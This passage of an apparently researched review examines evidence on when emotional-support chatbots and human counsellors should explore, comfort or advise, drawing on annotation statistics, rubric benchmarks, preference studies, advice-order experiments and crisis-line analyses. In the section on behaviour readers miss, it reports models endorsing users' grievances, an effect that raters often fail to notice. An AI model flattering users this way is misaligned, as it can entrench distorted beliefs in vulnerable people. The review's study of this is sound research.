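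In one post, a 16-year-old writes that his girlfriend is pregnant. When Llama was given the whole post, it acknowledged his feelings, encouraged him and listed four or more suggestions in a single reply. When it was given only the first fragment, in which he calls himself stupid and asks for help, it reassured him and asked what was going on. It gave practical advice in the second turn, praise in the third, and more of both in the fourth. Llama therefore began by exploring the problem only when it received the post in fragments.

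This comparison is only an illustration. Gradual disclosure doesn't stop models from advising, since Llama gave advice in 58.9% of the 3,170 turns in which it answered a fragment. Star and colleagues can't say how often the models explored, because their coding scheme has no category for questions. The fragments were also fixed in advance, so Llama's question to the boy couldn't affect what he said next.

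### How labelling errors distort order

Every measure of order depends on labels, and the studies report the accuracy of their labels with different statistics. Chiu and colleagues use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all thirteen behaviours. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of a classifier's labels that are right and recall (R) is the share of real uses of a behaviour that it finds. Their classifier scored 57.7%, compared with 14.1% for random labels. For a single behaviour, a classifier could score about 58% by finding 58 of 100 real uses and adding 42 false ones.

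Baldo and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Because a turn can have several labels, they count partial disagreement. If one psychologist codes a turn as question and reflection and another codes it only as question, the disagreement is 1/2 because they share one of two labels. The psychologists' average alpha was 0.627, which means that they disagreed 37% as much as expected by chance, not that they agreed on 63% of turns. The classifier's average agreement with them was 0.644. For the move that strengthens a client's readiness to change, the psychologists' alpha was only 0.185. This matters for timing, because counsellors in motivational interviewing are supposed to judge readiness before planning.

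Star and colleagues report kappa, the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible beyond chance. For validation, their two human annotators reached only 0.16. If each had marked validation in half of the turns, they would have agreed on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.16 would mean they agreed on 58%. The model that labelled the full data also found validation more often than either annotator. It did much better on advice, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.54 against the two annotators. A claim that a model advises a lot is therefore better supported than a claim that it validates first. Baldo and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by merging validation and reflection into one category, on which their psychologists reached an alpha of 0.65, but the merged category can't show which of the two came first.

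Even a small error rate can change the first-use turn. Suppose a classifier wrongly finds a suggestion in 5% of the turns that don't contain one. If a supporter takes ten turns and never makes a suggestion, the chance that the classifier labels all ten correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%. In the other 40% of these conversations, it records a first suggestion that never happened.

The same error makes patient supporters look less patient than they are. Suppose the classifier always recognizes a real suggestion. If the first one comes in turn 8, the recorded first use averages 6.7, and if it comes in turn 3, the average is 2.9, so a gap of five turns shrinks to less than four. If the error rate is equal for models and humans, false labels therefore tend to hide differences in timing rather than create them. Missed labels, by contrast, make a first use look later than it was.

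The rates may not be equal, however, because models write longer replies. Suppose the chance of a false label is 1% per sentence. Over five turns, a human who writes two sentences per turn has about a 10% chance of getting at least one false label, while a model that writes ten sentences per turn has about a 39% chance. The model would seem to advise earlier even if neither had given any advice.

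Errors of this size could easily explain why GPT-4 reached problem-solving half a turn before the average counsellor in Chiu and colleagues' study. They are less likely to explain the gaps of up to nine turns between good and poor counsellors. Software errors cannot explain why Scholich and colleagues found so many suggestions and so few questions, because human raters coded those replies.

Disagreement between experts also makes a single human answer too narrow a target. Baldo and colleagues had their models write four replies to the same point in a session and checked whether at least one used the therapist's move. The rate was 55% when they counted only moves that at least three of the five psychologists had seen in the therapist's turn, and 66% when they counted any move that at least one psychologist had seen. The replies were the same in both cases, so the 11-point difference came entirely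 from the choice of reference. Even with the broader reference, all four replies missed the therapist's move about a third of the time.

### Rubrics built on the three stages

In another kind of test, a judge decides which of two conversations better follows counselling theory, without using a human reply. Madani and Srihari (2025) built such a test, *ESC-Judge*, from Hill's textbook. GPT-4o proposed criteria from the chapters on exploration, insight and action, and the researchers edited them down to nine. Several of these specify an order. The supporter should build trust through listening before offering interpretations, check that the seeker is ready for insight, and settle on a specific goal before planning.

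Madani and Srihari then tested three small models, each with and without instructions based on Hill's guidelines. These six agents talked to 25 simulated seekers, and o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, judged every pair of conversations with the same seeker. The agents with Hill's guidelines beat those without them at all three stages, with the smallest margin in the action stage.

The guidelines and the criteria come from the same book, so this result is partly circular. It shows that the models could follow the instructions and that the judge could recognize when they did, but not that the instructed agents gave better support. A supporter who immediately gives good advice to someone who asked for it could lose on several criteria, even though motivational interviewing allows advice on request. Madani and Srihari acknowledge that they rely on a single theory.

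Agreement with human judges doesn't remove the circularity, because the two annotators with PhD-level training used the same nine criteria. The paper's headline rates of 83% to 86% agreement with the model judge are also less secure than they seem, because they rest on few cases. After the researchers dropped ties and combined the criteria for each stage, the annotators and the judge agreed on 23 of 27 cases for action, 24 of 28 for exploration and 24 of 29 for insight. On single criteria, agreement was 91% for empathic understanding but lowest for readiness for insight, the criterion that depends most on timing, at 58%, where chance would give 50%.

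Zhu and colleagues introduce a similar circularity in training. They reward their model for producing sequences with a small edit distance from the human ones in ESConv, then use the same distance as one of their measures of success. Since ESConv's supporters had studied the three stages, the model learns the three-stage scheme from their conversations.

One of Madani and Srihari's examples shows what a stage-based score can miss. A seeker is struggling to combine a PhD with family life. An agent given Hill's guidelines keeps asking about the seeker's guilt and scores higher on exploration. An agent without the guidelines soon offers a numbered list of tips. The seeker thanks it and says that setting clearer boundaries would be worthwhile, but the exploration score doesn't measure that.

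## The view that human order is the wrong standard

Departing from the human order is a fault in a model only if the human order would have helped the seeker more, and counting strategies can't show that. ESConv's supporters follow no common sequence. Counselling manuals mostly describe meetings with a professional, whereas a chatbot's user may type one message and leave. Readers also often prefer a model's reply to a person's, as Bai and colleagues' raters did, even when the two use different strategies. On this view, a measured mismatch may show only that a chatbot's job differs from a counsellor's.

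### Disagreement among psychiatrists

If experts can't agree on what a good reply is, no single expert's choice can be the correct answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, attention problems and other conditions. The replies came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

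The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between replies rather than from differences between raters or from error. A value below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. The table shows five of the eight qualities and the pooled result, with Krippendorff's alpha for comparison.

| Quality | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
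|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| All eight pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 |

Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were applying different principles. The first began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third about whether the reply suited the person's culture. They differed most over boundaries. The third psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the replies a 2. The first was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

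Using more raters would make the average more reliable. If single ratings have an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). This is 0.53 for these three psychiatrists, and nine would bring it above 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent agreement. But Jafari and colleagues object that an average of incompatible principles may not match any psychiatrist's actual judgement. The same objection applies to an "average human order" drawn from many supporters.

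The figures may overstate the disagreement. This form of the intraclass correlation counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, so it would fall if one psychiatrist scored every reply one point lower than another, even though both ranked the replies identically. It also falls when the replies are similar, as competent models' replies often are. The ratings were typically about half a point from the average on a five-point scale. The spread was slightly larger for replies about suicidal thoughts (0.60) than for replies about attention problems (0.46).

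The third psychiatrist's high scores on the harm scales are also unclear evidence of strictness. Jafari and colleagues take them to mean that the replies seemed more dangerous, but elsewhere they say that 5 is the best score on every scale, in which case high scores would mean the replies seemed less dangerous.

The study's results are a good reason to distrust one expert's judgment of one reply, including a judgment that the reply gave advice too soon. They don't show that psychiatrists disagree about exploring before advising, because every reply answered a single message and none of the eight qualities concerned timing.

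### A typed chat and an hour of therapy

Typing is slower than talking, so minutes or turns measured in spoken counselling are a poor guide to chat. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), twelve trained peer supporters in Singapore typed with a distressed client played by GPT-4o. Peer supporters give non-clinical help and draw partly on their own experience of distress. An average chat lasted 30 minutes and contained 34 messages of just under 30 words each, a total of fewer than 1,000 words, which two people could speak in six or seven minutes. A counsellor who explores a client's situation for the first 20 minutes of a session therefore hears far more than 20 minutes of typed chat could contain.

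A counsellor can also expect the person to stay for the hour, and usually to come back. If a chatbot's user has a 20% chance of leaving after each reply, advice in the first reply reaches everyone, advice in the third reaches 64%, and advice in the fifth reaches 41%. Waiting until the third reply is then worthwhile only if the two earlier exchanges make the advice at least about 1.6 times as useful (1/0.64). The 20% is an assumption, but the calculation makes a reasonable case for advising earlier in a chat than in a consulting room.

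It also assumes that people leave at random, which they probably don't. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". A therapist in Scholich and colleagues' study made a similar prediction about advice that ignored a man's family background. If unsuitable advice drives people away, giving it early loses some of the users it was meant to reach.

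Some seekers explain their problem without being asked. A 300-word first message that covers what happened, what the writer has tried and what she wants to know may leave little to ask. Someone who asks only which benefit form to fill in is already requesting advice.

Seekers may also need less time to feel safe with a chatbot. In six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative evaluation less after support from an AI than after support from a human. Hill's exploration stage is partly meant to build a relationship in which the person can speak freely, so that part could be shorter if a chatbot's user already feels able to. This is only an inference, because the studies compared support from different sources, not support given in different orders.

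These differences affect how long the supporter should explore more than whether the supporter needs to, because a typed message can leave out an important fact just as a spoken one can.

### What people value in a single message

The most direct support for early advice comes from five studies with 1,233 participants, published in the journal *Emotion*. The University of Manchester and Durham University describe them in announcements that share the title *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026). The researchers compared messages written by people with messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. The messages responded to everyday scenarios, such as being passed over for promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. Participants weren't told who had written a message, although many guessed correctly.

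In scenarios involving anger and fear, participants found the models' messages more supportive than people's and felt better after them. In scenarios involving sadness, both worked equally well. The researchers then looked for the cause of the models' advantage. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, a preprint that appears to describe the same project, reports one study of 196 people that tested validation and another of 188 that tested what it calls actionable support. Adding or removing validation did not change how helpful the messages were. Specific suggestions, such as breathing techniques, step-by-step ways to rethink a situation and practical next steps, made messages more helpful whether a person or a model had written them. According to Belén López-Pérez, one of the researchers, people more typically suggest a walk or a cup of tea.

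Concrete suggestions in a first message helped, but the acknowledgement of feelings that counsellors put first added no measurable benefit. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that models should hold back advice.

But a short scenario contains the whole problem, so a supporter has no hidden facts to discover and advice can hardly be premature. The results might differ if the reader had an undisclosed reason they couldn't follow the suggestion. Participants also judged complete messages and had no chance to answer a question. The research shows that specific advice beats vague advice when both are given immediately, but it doesn't test whether the same advice would have worked better three turns later.

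Earlier research instead supports giving fewer suggestions. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a study that linked AI responses to more hope and less distress, and in which the AI avoided overwhelming people with practical suggestions. The two findings are compatible if one usable suggestion helps and a long list doesn't, but neither study seems to have tested that directly.

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) paired licensed therapists' answers to 90 questions posted on a public website with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Both the 150 ordinary users and the 23 licensed therapists who rated the answers found the models' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive. Yet 74% of participants said they would go to a human therapist if they needed support.

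Therapists writing a single public answer cannot ask, wait and adjust, and ordering strategies depends on those skills. The comparison is fair as a test of single public answers, but it is weak evidence of how the same therapists would do in a conversation. The same limit applies to the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, which reports that AI produced empathetic responses more consistently than people trained for crisis work.

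### Replies in a continuing conversation

*HEART* comes closer to testing order, because its raters saw the conversation that led up to each reply. Iyer and colleagues took 280 emotionally difficult moments from ESConv and made 20 more in which the seeker was hostile or resisted help. For each moment, sixteen models and three people from a pool of twelve, which included clinicians, wrote the supporter's next message. Every message had to be one to three sentences long, so the models couldn't win by writing longer, more comprehensive replies.

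When comparing a model's reply with a person's, human raters without a scoring guide chose the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and the rest were ties. ESConv's original replies ranked last overall, below all sixteen models. Several of the tests that show a mismatch between models and people use ESConv's supporters as the standard, so a model trained to match those supporters would imitate the lowest-ranked replies.

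The new human replies also ranked far above the original ones, but this is weaker evidence that ESConv's supporters replied badly than it seems, because selection alone could account for the gap. For each conversation, the ranking used the best of three new replies. If all four human replies were equally good on average, the best of the three would still beat the original 75% of the time. The actual gap of 167 Elo points predicts that the new reply would win 72% of the time.

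People used the fifteen strategies in *HEART* more evenly than the models did. The standard deviation of the strategies' usage rates was 16.3 percentage points for people and between 20.8 and 22.9 for the GPT, Llama and Gemini families. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. Iyer and colleagues interpret people's more even use as a sign that they adapt to the seeker. But pooling replies from twelve writers who each had a different habit could produce the same evenness. The models' prompts also included an instruction to acknowledge feelings, which probably narrowed their range.

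The hostile conversations are more informative about adaptation. In these, the leading models only matched people, having outperformed them elsewhere. Human writers more often named the tension or set a limit, while the models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in other conversations. SAMHSA advises counsellors in its manual to change direction at such moments, so the models were weakest when a change of strategy mattered most. However, twenty conversations is a small sample, and Hippocratic AI, which took part in the research, has a commercial interest in the benchmark, on which its own model came second.

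*HEART* can show whether raters like a strategy at a given point in a conversation, but not what the strategy leads to, because the conversation stops after the reply. Iyer and colleagues themselves warn that an awkward reply that states a hard truth might help more than a pleasant one.

### Behaviour that readers miss

The argument from preference also depends on people noticing what matters in a reply. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 in *What Users Cannot See*. The model answered 2,991 Reddit posts, about half venting and half asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as the writer's close friend and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two other models scored 8,930 of the replies on nine behaviours in three groups.

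Soothing covers comfort, validation and support for the writer's worth. Reframing offers another way to see the situation. Endorsing means agreeing with the writer's account of the cause or who is to blame, or heightening the writer's emotion. Suppose the woman who lost her job writes that her manager had always wanted her gone. "Losing a job after eleven years hurts" validates her feelings, whereas "He was clearly looking for an excuse" endorses her explanation. The table shows how much each of the two roles changed the replies compared with those written without a role, in standard deviations.

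| Behaviour | As a friend | As a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both the friend and therapist roles made the replies more comforting. Replies as a friend agreed with the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than replies as a therapist, which questioned it more.

Chi and colleagues then showed each of 94 American adults one post and its three replies. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the friend's replies averaged 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78, a difference within the range the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter. The participants also coded the behaviours, using a simplified guide. By majority vote, they found 60% of the instances of endorsing, 86% of soothing and 67% of reframing that two clinically trained annotators had both identified.

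This weakens the inference that replies people like do no harm. If readers rate a reply that confirms a grievance as just as helpful as one that questions it, their ratings may also not reflect whether a suggestion came too early.

The detection rate is based on only 30 instances. Readers found 18 of them, and the 95% confidence interval is 42% to 75%. Readers did only slightly better on reframing, so endorsing may not be uniquely hard to detect. The trained annotators also had difficulty with endorsing. Their agreement on it was 0.40 on a weighted kappa, compared with 0.80 on soothing, so the clinical standard is inconsistent here, as it was among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists.

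Endorsing isn't always a mistake either, since someone whose employer has treated her unfairly may need to hear that. Chi and colleagues didn't measure effects on the people who wrote the posts, and they studied only first replies, so their results can't settle any question about order.

### Two readings of the same chats

The peer supporters in Sim and colleagues' study said they had avoided giving advice. One described a "very subconscious effort" to make the client feel that they were in it together. Six mental health professionals, mostly counsellors, then watched recordings of the chats and saw premature advice in both short and long ones. Sometimes the advice came before the supporter had explored the problem. In longer chats, it sometimes became more directive as the conversation went on.

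The professionals criticized one chat for more than ten minutes of small talk that delayed the client's disclosure, and then for directive suggestions made without checking whether the client was ready. They found another too much like an interrogation. A supporter can evidently be too slow and too hasty in the same conversation, and a single first-use turn isn't enough to detect this.

Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of the supporter's role. Peer support values equality and shared experience, and the professionals accepted informal reassurance and brief self-disclosure from peer supporters even where counselling norms would discourage them. Sim and colleagues therefore treat the professionals' assessments as one perspective rather than a benchmark. A general chatbot has no agreed role, so it is even less clear whether it should be judged as a friend, a peer supporter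 or a counsellor.

However, both groups thought that supporters should be slow to give advice, but they disagreed about whether the supporters had been. Participants in Kumar and colleagues' study misjudged their own conversations in a similar way. These findings are a reason to distrust supporters' accounts of the order they followed, but they are a poor argument against exploring first.

Only one professional assessed each chat, so the study couldn't measure how much they agreed with one another. The simulated client also made giving advice look easier than it is. Several professionals found it too agreeable, and in one chat it accepted the first suggestion with little resistance. A real client might have pushed back and shown the supporter that the advice had come too soon.

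### When a mismatch is a fault

A mismatch with human order is not in itself a fault. When a seeker asks which benefit form they need, a model that answers in its first reply departs from ESConv's pattern but may serve them well. A model that asks one question where a counsellor would ask six may also serve the seeker well if they have already written out the whole story. A critic who calls such a reply wrong has to name what the model failed to learn or do for that seeker.

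A critic can often show that a reply is badly ordered without using human counselling as the standard. The budget plan that depends on an uninformed husband is bad advice in any medium, whichever psychiatrist rates it. A reply that comforts someone who feels like a burden, but leaves the question about suicide for later, may do far more harm than a slow answer to a question about a form. Some orders can be wrong even if several are acceptable. The preference studies can't establish that every order is acceptable, because none of them gave people the same questions, comfort and advice in two different orders and compared how they fared.

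## Does the order affect the person being helped?

*When Should Advice Be Given?* (Feng, 2014) is the clearest experiment on order. It gave students the same comfort, questions and advice from a friend in different orders, then asked them how good the advice was and whether they would follow it. The experiment involved no chatbot. Studies of real counselling and of chatbots are closer to the conversations this report covers, but they separate the effect of order from other influences much less well.

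### Advice from a friend, on paper

In the integrated model of advice-giving, by the communication researcher Bo Feng, a supporter first comforts the seeker, then asks about the problem and helps to analyse it, and only then gives advice. Comfort is meant to ease the fear or anger that makes advice hard to take in. The questions are meant to show whether the seeker needs advice and to rule out suggestions she has already tried. Liu and colleagues' scheme for ESConv also ends with advice, but puts exploration before comfort.

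In the experiment, 572 American and 540 Chinese students each read one conversation about a failed exam or an underpaid part-time job. Feng wrote eleven versions: the six possible orders of comfort, questions and advice, four versions that left out either comfort or questions, and one with advice alone. The table shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Quality of the advice | Intention to follow it |
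|---|---|---|
| Comfort before advice | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| Comfort after advice | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| No comfort | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| Questions before advice | 5.76 | 5.28 |
| Questions after advice | 5.15 | 4.96 |
| No questions | 5.21 | 4.82 |

Students preferred advice that came after comfort or questions, but the effects were modest. The presence and position of comfort accounted for about 5% of the variation in rated quality and 3% of the variation in intention to follow the advice. For questions, the figures were 4% and 2%.

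The two comparisons also overlap, because questions came before the advice in two of the four versions with comfort before it, but in only one of the four with comfort after it. If the groups were equal in size and the two effects simply add up, moving comfort ahead of the advice raised the advice's rated quality by only about 0.10 points, while moving the questions ahead raised it by 0.58. The corresponding gains in intention to follow the advice were closer, at 0.32 for comfort and 0.24 for questions.

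Feng also compared her full sequence with one that put questions before comfort, as ESConv's scheme does. Putting comfort first scored about half a standard deviation higher on both measures. However, the published averages seem wrong. Feng reports 5.68 for quality and 6.11 for intention for her sequence, although students rated quality higher than intention in every other comparison. If the groups were similar in size, 5.68 would also mean that advice straight after comfort, with no questions before it, scored about 6.07, higher than her full sequence. The two averages may have been swapped in print. If they weren't, the experiment contradicts the claim that the full sequence makes advice seem best.

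Feng kept the advice the same in every version, so the questions could not improve it. The experiment therefore shows how order changes the way people receive advice. It leaves out the main benefit that critics of early advice see in asking first, which is learning facts that could change the advice, such as that the husband doesn't know. In both conversations, the person with the problem also said they didn't know what to do, which came close to asking for advice. Feng suspects that this weakened the effect of what came before the advice.

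Other tests support offering comfort before advice more consistently than asking questions before it. In her 2009 experiment with European American students, Feng found no advantage for advice that followed questions. *Explaining the Effectiveness of the Integrated Model of Advice-Giving in Supportive Interactions* traced the effect of comfort to the recipient's sense that the friend thinks well of them, but found no such explanation for the effect of questions. *Advice Padded With Encouragement* tested a fourth step, support for the person's self-esteem. In two experiments, with 371 and 364 participants, putting this step after the advice did not significantly improve people's ratings of the advice.

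### Wanted and unwanted advice

Feng built partly on the work of Daena Goldsmith, who studied how the turns before advice make it seem welcome or intrusive. A person can ask for advice, invite it by describing a problem, or get it unprompted. Goldsmith observed 93 episodes of advice among middle-class Americans, sorted them into six sequences, and had 420 students rate sample dialogues. The sequence substantially affected how solicited the advice seemed, and solicited advice seemed more respectful.

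Chatbot users in Suh and colleagues' study were often frustrated by advice they hadn't asked for. One wanted the chatbot "to understand when to ask questions, validate emotions and give advice".

Studies of conversations between real friends give less consistent results than studies of written scenarios. MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Emotional Support Quality on Advice Evaluation and Outcomes*, had 228 people discuss a current problem with a friend. Better emotional support made the friend's advice seem more polite and better in content, so it was better received. This agrees with Feng, although the researchers measured the quality of the comfort, not its timing. In *Advisor Interaction Goals and Verbal Messages*, however, both parties rated advisers as more helpful when the advisers had a stronger desire to solve the problem, but not when they had a stronger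 desire to give emotional support.

### Crisis counselling by text message

Unlike the advice experiments, *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) uses reports from people in real distress. The researchers analysed 80,885 text-message conversations between 408 crisis counsellors and the people who contacted them. About a fifth of those people said afterwards whether they felt better, the same or worse. Of the 113 counsellors with enough rated conversations, the researchers compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful.

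The researchers identified the stages by training a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers something unobserved (here, the stage of a conversation) from something observed (the words in each message). The model could only stay in a stage or move to the next. It produced five stages: introductions, presenting the problem, exploring it, solving it and wrapping up. In conversations of similar length, the more successful counsellors moved past the presentation of the problem sooner and spent more messages on solving it.

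This favours the view that supporters should move the conversation forward, but the successful counsellors still explored the person's situation, and they seem to have done so efficiently rather than briefly. When people opened with nearly identical accounts, the successful counsellors checked their understanding without adding an opinion or advice in 12.6% of replies, compared with 4.1% for the others. The successful counsellors' replies were also about a third longer.

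We can learn little about the best order from these stages, however. The model couldn't return to an earlier stage, so it would miss a counsellor going back to exploring after a failed suggestion. Stage lengths also barely helped Althoff and colleagues predict which conversations would succeed. Adding them raised the chance of ranking a successful conversation above an unsuccessful one from 0.553 to 0.561, where guessing would give 0.5.

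Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, used later data from the same service, Crisis Text Line, to measure whether each message pushes the conversation forward or responds to what the person has said. They call this its orientation. For a phrase w, it is

Ω(w) = spread of the messages before w − spread of the replies after w.

Software turns the messages into points in a space where similar messages lie close together, and the spread is the average distance of those points from their centre. "Have you confided in anyone?" can follow many kinds of message, but the answer is usually about a friend or relative. The replies are less spread out than the messages before the question, so Ω is positive and the phrase counts as pointing forward. "That sounds frustrating" follows a narrow range of complaints but can get many kinds of reply,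 so Ω is negative and the phrase counts as looking back.

Counsellors focused more on moving the conversation forward as it went on, as their training teaches. But on average, they focused more on what the person had already said in conversations that people rated as helpful than in those rated as unhelpful. In the longest conversations, counsellors did less of both. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil take this as a sign that counsellors need to do both.

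One study links success to more problem-solving, and the other links helpfulness to looking back. Both findings can be true if good counsellors reach the problem-solving stage early and keep reflecting once they are there. For example, a counsellor who praises a person's own idea for coping is solving the problem and looking back in the same message. The outcomes also differ, since someone can find a conversation helpful without feeling better.

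### Why success may come from easier clients

A person who explains the trouble clearly and is ready to think about next steps lets the counsellor start problem-solving early. They are also more likely to feel better afterwards, whatever the counsellor does. Early problem-solving may therefore be associated with better outcomes without causing them, because it happens in easier conversations.

Althoff and colleagues took some precautions against this. Both groups of counsellors dealt with similar issues and took the next person in the queue about equally often, and the comparison of stages gave good and bad outcomes equal weight. But the successful counsellors' clients wrote slightly longer opening accounts (12.1 words against 10.7), and longer accounts were associated with better outcomes. Some counsellors could also have ended up in their group by chance. A counsellor with 16 rated conversations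 and a true success rate of 62% would score below 50% or above 74% about a third of the time.

Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, set out the problem formally. The difference between the outcomes of two counsellors, J and K, is the sum of two parts:

- J's result with J's clients, minus the result K would have had with J's clients. This is the effect of the counsellor.
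- The result K would have had with J's clients, minus K's result with K's own clients. This is the effect of having different clients.

Suppose 80% of counsellor J's clients and 70% of counsellor K's found the conversation helpful, but K would have reached 76% with J's clients. Then only 4 points of the 10-point difference come from J. Nobody observes the 76%, so the researchers had to estimate indirectly how much of the difference came from the counsellor. They compared counsellors only within the same shift, because the service assigns people to counsellors at random within a shift.

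Counsellors' reactions to clients are another source of bias. A grateful client makes a counsellor say "you're welcome" more often, but teaching counsellors to say it wouldn't help clients. To remove this bias, Zhang and colleagues measured each counsellor's habits in one half of their conversations and the outcomes in the other half.

After both corrections were applied to 4,861 counsellors, the strong link between longer conversations and a proper ending disappeared. Clients and circumstances explained most of the link between a positive tone and good outcomes. Writing longer messages and staying close to the person's own words were still associated with better ratings. A model using the counsellors' habits could pick the better-rated of two counsellors 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

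Zhang and colleagues did not test when counsellors asked, comforted or advised. Researchers could apply the same method to the turn in which a counsellor first makes a suggestion, without experimenting on people in crisis. Until someone does this, the finding that successful counsellors move on sooner remains a correlation, which could partly reflect clients who were easier to help. The result on looking back is somewhat more reliable, because Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found the same pattern when they compared counsellors instead of individual conversations.

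### The client's next statement

Research on motivational interviewing often uses a much shorter interval. Coders label each counsellor action and the client's next statement, then calculate the transition probabilities between them. They look especially for change talk, in which clients give their own reasons for changing. The theory predicts that reflections will lead to change talk, and that warnings and unsolicited advice will lead clients to argue for staying the same.

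Change talk may follow reflections unusually often even if reflection doesn't encourage it, because counsellors may reflect most when a client is already talking about change and will probably continue. This could explain the difference if, for example, change talk followed 30% of reflections but only 20% of all the counsellor's turns. Coders can reduce this problem by comparing only turns that follow the same kind of client statement. They can check, for instance, whether a reflection leads to change talk more often than a question does when the client has just defended her drinking.

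Even then, the client's next statement is not the most important outcome. Goates-Jones found that people explore more after a reflection, but that does not necessarily mean they feel or manage better afterwards.

### Experiments with chatbots

*From Dyads to Groups* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing order with a language model. Participants recalled a real conflict or worry and discussed it in a group chat with two GPT-4o chatbots for at least five rounds. In one condition, the first chatbot gave emotional support and the second gave information and advice. A second condition reversed these roles. Three more conditions had two emotional chatbots, two informational ones, or two with no assigned role. Afterwards, participants rated whether they felt better, could cope better and had fewer negative feelings. The analysis covered 215 people, most of whom took part in two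 sessions.

| Chatbots, in order of reply | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Emotional, then informational | 5.01 |
| Informational, then emotional | 4.90 |
| No assigned roles | 4.82 |
| Both emotional | 4.59 |
| Both informational | 4.30 |

The order of the two replies made a difference of only 0.11 points. If the sessions were divided evenly between the conditions, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −0.4 to 0.6. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a quarter of a point, which was the difference in Feng's quality ratings between giving comfort before advice and giving it after. The study therefore can't show that order is unimportant.

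Hu and colleagues conclude that the mix of support matters, but the overall difference between the five conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). They have stronger evidence that people felt less connected to two emotional or two informational chatbots than to two without assigned roles.

The experiment also varied order only within a round, before participants could reply. The result is therefore relevant to how a model should order a single message, but not to whether it should wait until a later turn to give advice.

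Users' accounts favour asking questions first. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of a chatbot that responds to people's emotions in real time, fourteen participants valued questions that clarified their situation. One felt the chatbot understood it well after "going back and forth three, four times", but another found the questions missed the issue. Mood also improved slightly more in sessions where people felt better understood, with a correlation of 0.134, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The study did not assign people to get questions early or late, so those whose mood was already improving may have felt better understood as a result.

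### Why the clinical trials don't settle it

Trials of therapy chatbots measure whether people get better, which studies of single replies do not. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in symptoms among people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder who used Therabot, a chatbot built at the university. It reports 106 participants, while *The Digital Mirror*, a review, describes the same trial, by Heinz and colleagues, as a month of treatment with 210 patients, presumably including a comparison group.

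The trial is good evidence that a chatbot designed for therapy can help people with diagnosed conditions, but it didn't test the order of Therabot's questions, comfort, exercises and advice. It compared people who used the chatbot with people who didn't, so it doesn't show whether the same elements in another order would have worked better, worse or equally well.

*A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of AI therapy with human therapists. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one typed session with an ordinary language model, the same model with an added system for clinical reasoning, or one of six licensed therapists. Raters judged the transcripts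 without knowing who had conducted the session. The model with the added system scored 43% higher than ordinary models and outscored the therapists.

The score reflects raters' judgement of skill in cognitive behavioural therapy, not whether the client recovered. If the scale rewards a well-structured session, a model can gain points for a good order whether or not that order helps the client. The added system may also have changed what the model said, not just when it said it. Limbic, which sells the system, designed the trial.

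In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to assessments alone. Comparing two chatbots comes closer to testing the effect of order, but these two differ in their whole approach, so a difference in outcomes could come from the content of their advice, their tone or their timing.

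### A test that would isolate order

A decisive test would give people the same support in different orders and follow them for weeks. But a supporter who asks questions first learns things that change the advice. Researchers who fix the advice in advance, as Feng did, remove a main reason for asking. If they let the advice change, they can't tell whether late advice works better because of its timing or because it is better informed.

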